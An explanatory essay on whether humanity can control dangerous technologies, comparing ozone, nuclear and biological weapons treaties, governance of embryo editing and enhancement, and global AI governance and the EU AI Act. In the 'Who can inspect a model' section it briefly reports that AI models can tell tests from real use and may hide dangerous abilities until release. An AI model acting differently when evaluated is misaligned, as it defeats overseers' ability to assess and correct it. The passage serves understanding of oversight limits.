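Three cases are too few to show statistically which of five possible explanations mattered most. Comparing the cases in pairs still rules out some simple answers, such as that military value decided everything. If it had, nuclear weapons would have spread the furthest and biological weapons would have been the easiest to give up. But the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban, apparently because it saw some value in the weapons and almost no chance of getting caught.

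The two-state game from the discussion of competition helps to explain why visibility matters. In that game, the longer a state can hide its cheating, the more both states must value the future for restraint to last. The makers of CFC-11 stayed hidden for about five years. With a delay that long, restraint lasts only if each state values next year's payoff at least 0.80 times as much as this year's. Biopreparat's work stayed hidden for about fourteen years after the convention came into force, and a delay of that length raises the minimum to 0.92.

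Substitutes make cheating less profitable, so a smaller penalty can deter it. If a good substitute cut the gain from cheating to a tenth, a tenth of the penalty would be enough. Countries could protect the ozone layer without giving up refrigerators, and companies could hope to sell the replacement chemicals. For countries like South Korea, an American promise of protection was a partial substitute for nuclear weapons, but it works only as long as they believe it.

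### Were these cases chosen because they are famous?

People who argue that humanity can restrain itself usually cite the Montreal Protocol, but the most celebrated environmental treaty is probably not typical. A fair test has to use attempts at control that nobody chose for their success.

Many attempts to control dangerous technologies failed. In 1899 the great powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several declined to renew the ban in 1907, when aircraft were becoming useful, and within a decade airships and aeroplanes were bombing cities. Climate change is a closer comparison with ozone, because carbon dioxide is also a gas that scientists can measure accurately. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* reports that the 2026 UN climate summit in Antalya ended without its main political decision, the first such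 failure since 2009. The United States had left the Paris Agreement and sent no delegation. According to the text that delegates rejected, the world would still warm by about 2.6°C even if every country carried out its current plan. Accurate measurement clearly isn't enough when almost everybody produces the gas and replacing its sources requires rebuilding much of the economy.

The broadest evidence is also discouraging. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled 224 studies of the effects of treaties and concluded that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims. Treaties on trade and finance were the main exception. In other fields, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed likely to help.

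Some successes are also little known. Leaded petrol poisoned people for most of a century, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars, though no global treaty required this. The control of chemical weapons is better known. The 1993 convention that bans them has inspectors, unlike the convention on biological weapons. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, but investigators documented the attacks and identified who was responsible.

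So the objection succeeds against the claim that global restraint usually works, but not against the weaker claim that restraint is possible, which needs only one real case. The less famous cases also suggest much the same conditions for restraint as the famous ones.

### Does luck count?

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

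Chin and colleagues define control as reliable, so a lucky escape doesn't count. But luck is hard to tell from reliability when the disaster has never happened. Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The chance of getting through 77 years without one is then 0.99⁷⁷, or 46 per cent. If the yearly chance was only 0.1 per cent, the figure is 93 per cent. The fact that there have been 77 years without nuclear war therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two to one. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years would be 63 per cent, and few people would call that control.

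Sandberg reaches a similar view from ethics. He holds that good conduct counts as a virtue only if it comes from good motives and skill instead of chance, and notes that a world of tense mutual deterrence can be peaceful for reasons that are not particularly good. To some extent, Arkhipov and Petrov were part of the system, and putting people in a position to refuse is a kind of safeguard. But that safeguard depended on who was on duty, and nobody had designed it that way.

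The slow spread of nuclear weapons is harder to attribute to luck, because it resulted from many separate decisions by many governments over six decades. Luck of another kind helped in the ozone case. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had happened to build its products around bromine compounds, the world would have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone was ready. Humanity was lucky that the problem was easy, but it solved the problem deliberately, which still counts as control. That success is weak evidence of how humanity would handle a harder problem.

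### Technologies that are cheap, useful and easily copied

The old methods of control are already becoming less effective for biology. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA for about $100,000. The Soviet biological weapons programme needed the resources of a state, so a ban on states at least applied to those who could run such a programme. As costs fall, a ban must cover more people.

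Control of a technology can survive the spread of knowledge about how to make it. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. Bombs remained rare because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. A technology whose design is easy to copy may still depend on a scarce material or machine, and controlling that can work as long as it stays scarce. Advanced AI currently needs large numbers of specialised chips, whereas a clinic could edit an embryo with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment.

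Substitutes can also help control enhancement and AI, provided the aim is to replace a dangerous version of a technology and leave people with most of its benefits. Payments to those who lose out and trade penalties for those who refuse to join can help too. But governments can't spot violations from a distance, because copying a file releases no gas to detect. Nor can they undo a violation the way they can dismantle a warhead, because they can't be sure of having deleted the last copy of a program.

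The most important difference may be the level of compliance needed. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chemicals in the air, so a phase-out of 99.5 per cent solves most of the problem even if somebody cheats. For a technology that can cause a catastrophe in a single use, 99.5 per cent compliance would be far too low. If 1,000 laboratories could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently had a 99.5 per cent chance of behaving responsibly, the chance that all of them would do so would be less than 1 per cent. Restraint could then succeed only if the number of capable laboratories were kept very small, or if society were made able to survive the failures.

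## Human enhancement, whether it can be governed and whether it would improve collective decisions

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, but a small team was able to do it anyway. He said he wanted to make the girls resistant to HIV, but Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is no proof he succeeded. A third edited child had been born by the time a court sentenced him to three years in prison at the end of 2019.

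The authorities acted too late for those children. Several scientists abroad had heard about the plan, but none made it public in time. The punishment may still have deterred others. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) describes He Jiankui as the only researcher known to have engineered embryos for implantation. But he announced his work himself, whereas a clinic selling edits to rich clients would keep quiet, and the edited children would look like any others.

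A more recent Chinese scandal suggests how easily a quiet case could go unnoticed. In 2025 a girl died in a trial of a gene-editing treatment at a leading Shanghai hospital. The treatment did not involve embryos and could not have affected descendants. Her parents say they paid $860,000 towards its development. The hospital's ethics board concluded that her death was "definitely related" to the treatment, but nobody told the public, and the researchers left the death out of a paper they published in February 2026. Journalists at *Science* and Retraction Watch revealed it in July. By November the authorities had fired two researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*. Joy Zhang of the University of Kent finds this case more worrying than He Jiankui's because it involved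 established scientists at one of China's most prestigious universities rather than a little-known entrepreneur.

### A ban with gaps

Most countries with a clear policy on heritable editing forbid it. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries have laws against it, and according to Wits University, no country explicitly permits it by law. Elsewhere the law is silent or unclear. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo says she fears this will lead to "genome-editing tourism".

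These rules are easier to undo than one would expect from their number. The one binding treaty on the subject, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, covers about thirty European countries but not China, the United States or Britain. The American ban depends on a clause that Congress has included in its yearly spending laws since 2015, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial. If Congress left the clause out of one year's law, companies could start applying to run trials.

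South Africa is a working example of one country trying to control heritable editing by setting a goal and revising it, though the process is slow and messy. Its 2024 research guidelines included a section on the subject. After scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected, the national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 and called for wider consultation. A public meeting in October 2026 reached no decision, and lawyers still disagree about whether the country's ban on reproductive cloning also covers editing.

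Scientists have repeatedly asked for something similar worldwide. In 2019 a group including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang proposed that governments each pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. In 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have since argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Governments have not adopted a global moratorium, and one would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention unless somebody could inspect clinics.

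### Companies that want to edit embryos

While governments debate, a few companies have begun preparing. Origin Genomics in New York tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and Preventive in San Francisco has similar aims. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, previously co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 because of what she called "co-founder conflict". She says she is moving slowly, with independent oversight, and wants only to prevent disease. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doubts that companies in this field are honest and thinks their real business is improving babies.

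Embryo editing has improved but is not ready for clinical use. Two studies in 2026 used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and found less chromosome damage in embryos than CRISPR had caused. But some embryos had the intended edit in only some of their cells, and both studies found unintended edits elsewhere. A clinic can't rule out either problem, because testing every cell would destroy the embryo. The first full test of an edit's safety would therefore come only after a child is born, which makes this an unusually severe case of Collingridge's dilemma.

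Holding back on embryo editing to prevent disease does little harm at present, because embryo testing is a good substitute for most families. If both parents carry a mutation for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of not having the disease, so a clinic can test several and implant a healthy one. Only in exceptionally rare cases would every embryo inherit a disorder. Testing doesn't work for everyone, though. NPR interviewed a couple with a family history of bowel cancer who went through several rounds of IVF, got one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy. They then invested in Origin and gave it three of their affected embryos.

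Embryo selection can't fully replace editing for enhancement, because it can only choose among combinations of the parents' own DNA, while editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. So the ban on editing will be hardest to maintain if editing for enhancement ever becomes practical. For now, researchers don't know which of the many variants involved in intelligence they would need to change.

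### Embryo screening and brain implants

Choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence is already legal in the United States, and companies advertise it. Nucleus Genomics offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. The main opposition has come from professional and industry bodies, which cannot forbid the service. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use this kind of screening. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

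A national ban would not necessarily stop people from choosing embryos by genetic score either. British clinics are not allowed to do this, but *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients had obtained their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company for scoring, which does not require moving the embryos abroad.

Brain implants face no comparable prohibition. Medical regulators decide whether a company may test one on patients, but they focus mainly on safety and have little say over whether healthy people should eventually have implants. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. It recommends that governments protect the privacy of brain data, and it advises against non-medical use in children and against monitoring employees' brains to raise productivity. The timing was good, since very few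 people have implants and no large industry yet depends on selling them to healthy customers. But the standard isn't binding, and it deals mostly with devices that read or alter one brain, so brain-to-brain interfaces may need further rules. Chile has gone further. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered an American company to delete a former senator's brain data.

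### How much embryo selection could add

If enhancement made people better at deciding together, loose rules might be a blessing. Embryo selection is the best place to check, because it exists and its effect is fairly easy to calculate. A clinic computes a polygenic score for each embryo, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents pick the highest. The expected gain over an average embryo is

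gain = *E*(*n*) × *σ*

where *E*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, and *σ* is the spread of predicted IQ among embryos from the same couple. *E*(*n*) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

To find *σ*, suppose the score explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ across a population. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10 = 4.7 points. Genetic variance among full siblings is about half that of the population, so the standard deviation is divided by √2, which gives *σ* as 3.4 points. With ten embryos, the expected gain is then 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 IQ points. The gain grows with the square root of the explained share, so doubling that share to 20 per cent would raise the gain only to about 7 points.

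Even 5 points is probably too high for such a score. Children in well-off families tend to do better partly because of their circumstances, and a polygenic score picks up some of the genetic differences that go along with those circumstances. That helps to predict differences between strangers, but embryos from one couple would grow up in the same family. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore argues that companies must check their scores on pairs of siblings. Lin's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (2026) found that about half of the predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. If a given difference in score predicts half as large a difference between siblings as between strangers, the gain from ten embryos falls to 2.6 points.

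Published estimates differ mainly because they assume scores of different quality. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern calculated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos with the best score available in 2016. His upper limit of about 9 assumes that common variants explain a third of the variance. A 2019 study in *Cell* also estimated about 3. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) combined two published scores and explained 12 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among young British adults.

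| | Best of five embryos | Best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Score explaining 10% of population variance | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| The same score, half as informative between siblings | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2019 study in *Cell* | 2.5 | 3 |
| Best score of 2016 | – | 3 |
| Upper limit for common variants | – | 9 |
| Nucleus's 2026 score | 5 | 7 |

Nucleus advertises 14 points, which is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who skip embryo testing would on average get a middling embryo, so the fair comparison is half the gap, about 7 points. The company reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of the short test it used. With that figure, the formula above gives 7.1 points, so the arithmetic is sound and any dispute has to be about the 19 per cent.

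An average gain from embryo selection does not make each choice between embryos reliable. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a score as accurate as Nucleus claims would identify the sibling with the higher IQ about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The evidence for other traits is also modest. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found that embryos' breast cancer scores usually differed little, and advised against using such screening on its own in routine care.

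The effect on humanity as a whole would be tiny. If selection added 5 points in a tenth of all births, the new generation's average would rise by half a point. IVF accounted for only 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, so even if all those couples had ten embryos to choose from, the average would rise by about 0.13 points. Most couples have far fewer. The scores also work badly outside the populations that supplied the data. Emily Merchant of UC Davis points out that the leading score for education explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans and almost none among people of colour, who make up most of the world.

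A small change in average IQ can have a larger effect at the extremes. In a normal distribution, about 1.35 people in 1,000 have an IQ above 145. Among children whose average is 5 points higher, the figure is about 3.8. If embryo selection produced this gain in a tenth of births, a generation would have about 18 per cent more people above 145. Some of them might become excellent diplomats, but others would speed up the research that governments are struggling to keep up with. An embryo implanted today will reach voting age around 2045, which may be after the most important decisions about AI have been made.

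### Would cleverer people judge better together?

The jury theorem implies that even a far stronger enhancement that reached everybody might not improve majority votes. In the earlier example with shared evidence, a very large group was right only 80 per cent of the time, because most people got the questions with misleading evidence wrong. If enhancement raised each person's accuracy on those questions from one in three to 45 per cent, the majority would still get them wrong, so the group would do no better. If it raised that accuracy above 50 per cent, most people would see through the misleading evidence, and the majority would almost always be right.

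Enhancement might therefore have no effect on a vast electorate's decisions until it moved voters past a threshold, and then have a large one. Better schools, honest news or a second independent study could move a population past the same threshold without enhancement. In small groups too, members' average IQ has been at best a modest predictor of how well the group performs.

Making decisions about dangerous technologies also requires people to cooperate. Intelligence can help with this when people deal with each other repeatedly, though in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma a more intelligent player just sees sooner that building the technology is in their own interest. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) had groups of people with higher or lower intelligence scores play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The more intelligent groups cooperated far more in the long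 run when players had to weigh an immediate gain from cheating against later losses. Agreeable and conscientious players also cooperated more, but only for a while.

This experiment supports the case for cognitive enhancement, but its conditions were very different from those facing states that can hide a programme for years or that expect a short lead in AI to be decisive. Players saw each other's moves after every round and could respond. Intelligence seems to help people find a cooperative arrangement when one would serve their interests, but it doesn't make them care about those the arrangement leaves out.

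### The case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think this lack of concern could destroy humanity. They have developed the argument since 2008, most fully in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. Human beings evolved in small groups with weak tools, and their moral feelings suit that life. People care deeply about relatives and neighbours, and much less about strangers or the distant future. They feel guiltier about harm they cause than about harm they allow, and their distress does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

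Modern technology has made these limits dangerous in two ways. A few people can now do enormous damage, and killing many people is generally easier than saving as many. Billions of others cause harm gradually, for instance by warming the climate, and nobody feels responsible. Democracy doesn't solve this second problem, because the voters who choose the government have the same feelings. Cognitive enhancement alone could make the threat from a few people worse, because it would also give malicious people more knowledge. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people must become more altruistic and more just, through moral education and, if safe methods can be found, through drugs or genetic changes.

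Their description of human psychology is plausible, but the ozone treaty suggests that psychology matters less than they think. Governments phased out CFCs by making restraint cheap and staying outside the treaty costly, so ordinary motives were enough and citizens did not have to become kinder.

Nobody has a moral enhancement that works. The best-known candidate was the hormone oxytocin, which seemed to make people more trusting in a 2005 experiment, but a much larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect on trust. Even a drug that did increase trust would be a questionable way to improve collective decisions, because a more trusting public is also easier to deceive.

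If something did make people more altruistic, it could in principle end the race between two states. In the earlier game, both states got 3 if both held back and 1 if both built, while a lone builder got 4 and its rival 0. If each state also counts its rival's payoff, at a fraction *a* of its own, then against a restrained rival, holding back is worth 3 + 3*a* and building is worth 4. Against a builder, holding back is worth 4*a* and building is worth 1 + *a*. In both cases, holding back is at least as good once *a* reaches 1/3, so a fairly modest concern for the rival is enough.

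If the drug makes only one state altruistic, that state holds back and gets 0, while its rival builds and gets 4. A government that foresaw this would want its rival's population to take the drug first.

### How many people would have to take it

The number of people who must become more moral depends on the danger, as does the level of compliance a treaty needs. Making half the population somewhat more generous would help against climate change, but not against a catastrophe that one person can cause. If one person in a million wanted to cause it, there would be 8,000 such people in the world. A perfect treatment given at random to 99 per cent of humanity would leave 80 of them untreated. In practice the number would probably be higher, because these people would be especially likely to refuse treatment.

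The philosopher Susan Levin argues in *Playing to lose* (Oxford University Press) that moral enhancement could have no exceptions. Persson and Savulescu compare it to education and to putting fluoride in drinking water. But public health measures often allow people to refuse, and most American states let parents refuse vaccination for religious reasons. A treatment meant to stop the last would-be mass murderer could not let anyone refuse.

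Compulsion on this scale would need an authority able to reach every person on Earth and overrule every government that objected. An authority that powerful could enforce limits on dangerous technologies directly, leaving little need for the drug. It would also have to decide which feelings count as moral, and it could be confident and wrong, as the officials who ran the sterilisation programmes of the twentieth century were. Universal moral enhancement therefore fails as a way of achieving collective control. Voluntary enhancement avoids these problems but has a much smaller benefit.

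### Whether unenhanced people could choose it

Persson and Savulescu's remedy also depends on the people it is meant to improve. If voters are too short-sighted to make sacrifices for a safer climate, it is hard to see why they would vote for a treatment whose main benefits go to strangers and future generations. Defenders can reply that people often take steps against their own weaknesses, as when a drinker pours away the whisky, and that a small improvement could make the next one easier. That reply works if enough people already recognise the weakness and can persuade the rest. But then voters might also be able to agree on climate policy directly.

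In *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) describe a deeper version of the problem, arguing that it may be impossible to choose some enhancements rationally. They draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and also changes what she values. Paul's main example is having a child. Lyreskog and McKeown argue that a rational choice requires enough information about the outcome, that this information is by definition unavailable before a transformative experience, and that some enhancements would be transformative. They compare the choice to a game show where a contestant who wants money must pick between a fluffy orange box and a shiny purple one. She knows a lot about the boxes, but none of it helps her choose.

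The argument applies to radical changes in thought or feeling and is weak against small ones. Nobody knows what swimming feels like before trying it, but people can watch swimmers, ask them about it and get out of the water. Lyreskog and McKeown acknowledge that the argument also concerns what is rational for a person by her own values. Someone could accept an enhancement she can't imagine because she believes it would make the world safer, much as soldiers accept experiences they can't imagine.

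This reply leaves a related problem for collective control. Blackford (2021) points out in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judge whether it was a good idea. Control requires people to notice mistakes and revise their goals, but if a treatment made everyone approve of it, their approval would be no evidence that it had gone well, just as the citizens' contentment in *Brave New World* is no evidence in favour of the world controllers.

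Blackford doesn't conclude that enhancement should stop. He thinks people may have no alternative to choosing by their current values, which already include some openness to change. He favours small steps over a sudden leap. Small steps are also sensible because, if only some people take each one, the rest can still compare the results by the old standards, and a society can turn back while some people still remember those standards.

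### Should the public decide?

Transhumanists disagree about whether the public should help decide how enhancement technology develops or stay out of the way. Max More, an early leader of the movement, proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 that puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. The same year, James Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* that democratic governments should test enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone. Both defend an adult's right to alter her own body.

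Levin doubts that transhumanists' commitment to free choice is stable. She argues that they leave every decision to the individual when they want to distance themselves from eugenics, but that some of them treat enhancement as a duty when they recommend it. Her main example is the principle of procreative beneficence, defended by Savulescu and others, which holds that parents are morally obliged to select the child who can expect the most well-being. Levin thinks that such reasoning leads naturally from moral duties to legal ones. That step is weaker than the rest of her argument, since most people think they have a duty to visit a lonely parent but hardly anyone wants the police to enforce it. Still, by calling refusal irrational, transhumanists do give future governments an excuse to make enhancement compulsory.

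Some enthusiasts speak for humanity without consulting it. In June 2025 around 100 people, including investors, scientists and company founders, met in Berkeley to discuss reproductive genetics, under a rule against revealing who had spoken. Undark reports that the physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, predicted that historians would highlight the meeting as part of the time "when humans seized control of their own evolution". If the attendees got what they wanted, they would have controlled at least the first steps, and the other eight billion people would have learned of those steps from YouTube videos.

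In the South African debate, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar defends individual choice more carefully. He argues that heritable editing should fall within people's constitutional right to make their own reproductive decisions, so the state would have to justify any restriction. He and his colleague Sheetal Soni also want a thorough legislative process that doesn't assume a particular result, so in his view individual rights and public decision-making are compatible. Parliament would decide what counts as a good enough reason to interfere.

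How much say the public should have over an enhancement depends on who bears the consequences. An adult who gets a brain implant takes most of the risk herself. Parents who edit an embryo impose risk on a child and descendants who cannot consent, though parents who decline to edit also make a choice for a child who may inherit a terrible disease. Selecting embryos for intelligence can also affect other families by making them feel compelled to keep up. When changes are heritable or competitive, leaving the decision to individuals is a policy that affects everyone, so the public has as good a claim to vote on it as on a ban.

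## How far governments and companies have steered AI

Very few people have an edited genome or a brain implant, but more than a billion use conversational AI every week. Governments and companies have been seriously trying to steer AI since about 2023. That is long enough to compare their efforts with the four requirements of control: a goal that people can set and revise, a working control loop, enough different responses, and compatible goals among the parts.

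### What governments have agreed

The four international AI summits held from November 2023 to February 2026 produced no binding rules. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Agreement then became harder, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025. India, which hosted the February 2026 summit, gave more weight to spreading AI's benefits.

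The United Nations has tried to include everybody. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel's 40 members come from every region and include Americans, Chinese and a Russian, yet they reached broad agreement on the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Their agreement is useful because governments that dispute the facts are unlikely to agree on a policy. But the panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and the General Assembly excluded military AI from its work. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

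The dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026, with delegates from nearly 170 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their statements and finds little common ground on principles. The joint statement from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statements from Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted human rights law to be the basis for governing AI. Access to the technology was the only recurring theme.

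IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions in preparation for the UN dialogue. Most groups put safety first, and only governments put building their own capacity first. In *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, Donmez (2026) quotes Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair of the dialogue, who called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not "stop the innovation".

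Humanity has something close to a shared goal for AI, which is to have more of it and to spread it more evenly, and it may well succeed. But that goal doesn't cover how powerful AI should become, or how soon, and the governments in Geneva settled neither question. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the dialogue called for global governance that is inclusive, beneficial and collaborative, which any country could accept without changing what it does.

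*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible". She urged smaller groups of countries to go ahead without waiting for the rest. The Council of Europe had already done so with a convention on AI, which it opened for signature in 2024. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and it lets them exempt national security and choose how to apply it to private companies.

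### Who can inspect a model

The sensing stage of the control loop works poorly because a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict what it will do afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, calls this the "evaluation gap". In one study it cites, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests.

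Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release. Developers have the best information, since they know what data they used and what went wrong in training. They also have internal systems that are more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders can't check the work by repeating it, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

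Outsiders need a company's consent to examine an unreleased AI model, whereas in the ozone case scientists could sample the air without the foam factories' permission. The United Nations panel says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, while makers of medicines and aircraft face rigorous independent assessment. It calls the institutions that could provide such assessment for AI "embryonic". Bengio and colleagues add that nobody conducts standardised external audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans.

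Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, are easier to study. But once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Closed models are easier to intervene in but harder to study. A government with the right to inspect them could do both, provided it had staff who understood what they were looking at. The panel says that most governments lack such staff, even in advanced economies.

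The panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, but finds that they rarely include any measurement of whether they work.

### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to turn goals for AI into law. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes heavier duties for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Cooley notes, but its provisions take effect in stages.

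Many of the EU AI Act's rules already apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the first bans took effect in February 2025. Makers of general-purpose models have had to document them and summarise their training data since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those companies since August 2026.

The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026. But the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Commission now lists 2 December 2027 as the start for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

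TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* gives the official reason, that technical standards and guidelines were not ready. It also mentions reports of lobbying by American and European technology companies and of pressure from Washington. Both explanations can be true. The standards were late, and so were several national authorities. By choosing fixed dates instead of tying the start date to the completion of the standards, lawmakers avoided rewarding companies for delay, since industry experts help draft the standards.

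Some critics think the delay solved nothing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers should have fixed it instead of giving themselves more time. Someone who wants stricter rules could also complain that lawmakers put off fixing the Act.

The amendment also strengthened the regulator's powers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now carry out inspections, compel companies to hand over information and impose repeated penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. In Ashby's terms, these powers increase the regulator's variety, although it will have to wait to use some of them.

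### How far AI moves while the law waits

The delay is easier to judge with a measure of how quickly AI is growing. Epoch AI estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, the amount sold per quarter grows over *m* months by a factor of

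growth = 2^(*m*/9)

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, 40 months later. If the amount of computing power sold per quarter keeps doubling every nine months, the industry will by then be selling about 22 times as much per quarter as when the Act entered into force.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Months after entry into force | Growth in computing power sold per quarter |
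|---|---|---|---|
| First bans | February 2025 | 6 | 1.6-fold |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 12 | 2.5-fold |
| High-risk duties, original date | August 2026 | 24 | 6.3-fold |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | December 2027 | 40 | 22-fold |
| High-risk duties, AI in products | August 2028 | 48 | 40-fold |

The postponement alone accounts for a factor of about 3.4. The figure of 22 is an extrapolation, and a model trained on 22 times as much computing power is not 22 times as clever. The figure also overstates the law's delay for the most powerful systems, because their makers' duties took effect after 12 months.

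The lag for high-risk uses may be longer than the table suggests. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be covered only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. An employer could keep using a 2027 recruitment tool for years without the new rules applying to it.

Defenders of regulation can reply that a law doesn't have to keep up with computing power. Duties to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to report serious accidents make sense however good the machine is. Rules that depend on a numerical threshold become outdated faster. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also improve models by giving them more computing power while they answer, which a training threshold doesn't capture.

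Regulators would also have few places to watch. The United Nations panel reports that at several steps in making AI chips, a single company holds at least 80 per cent of the world market. ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC manufactures the leading chips and Nvidia designs them. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. A regulator could inspect a few dozen companies far more easily than a billion users. Parson's examples of success in managing technological risk include technologies that only a small number of expert operators ran.

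I find this the best reason for thinking that someone could control AI.

  

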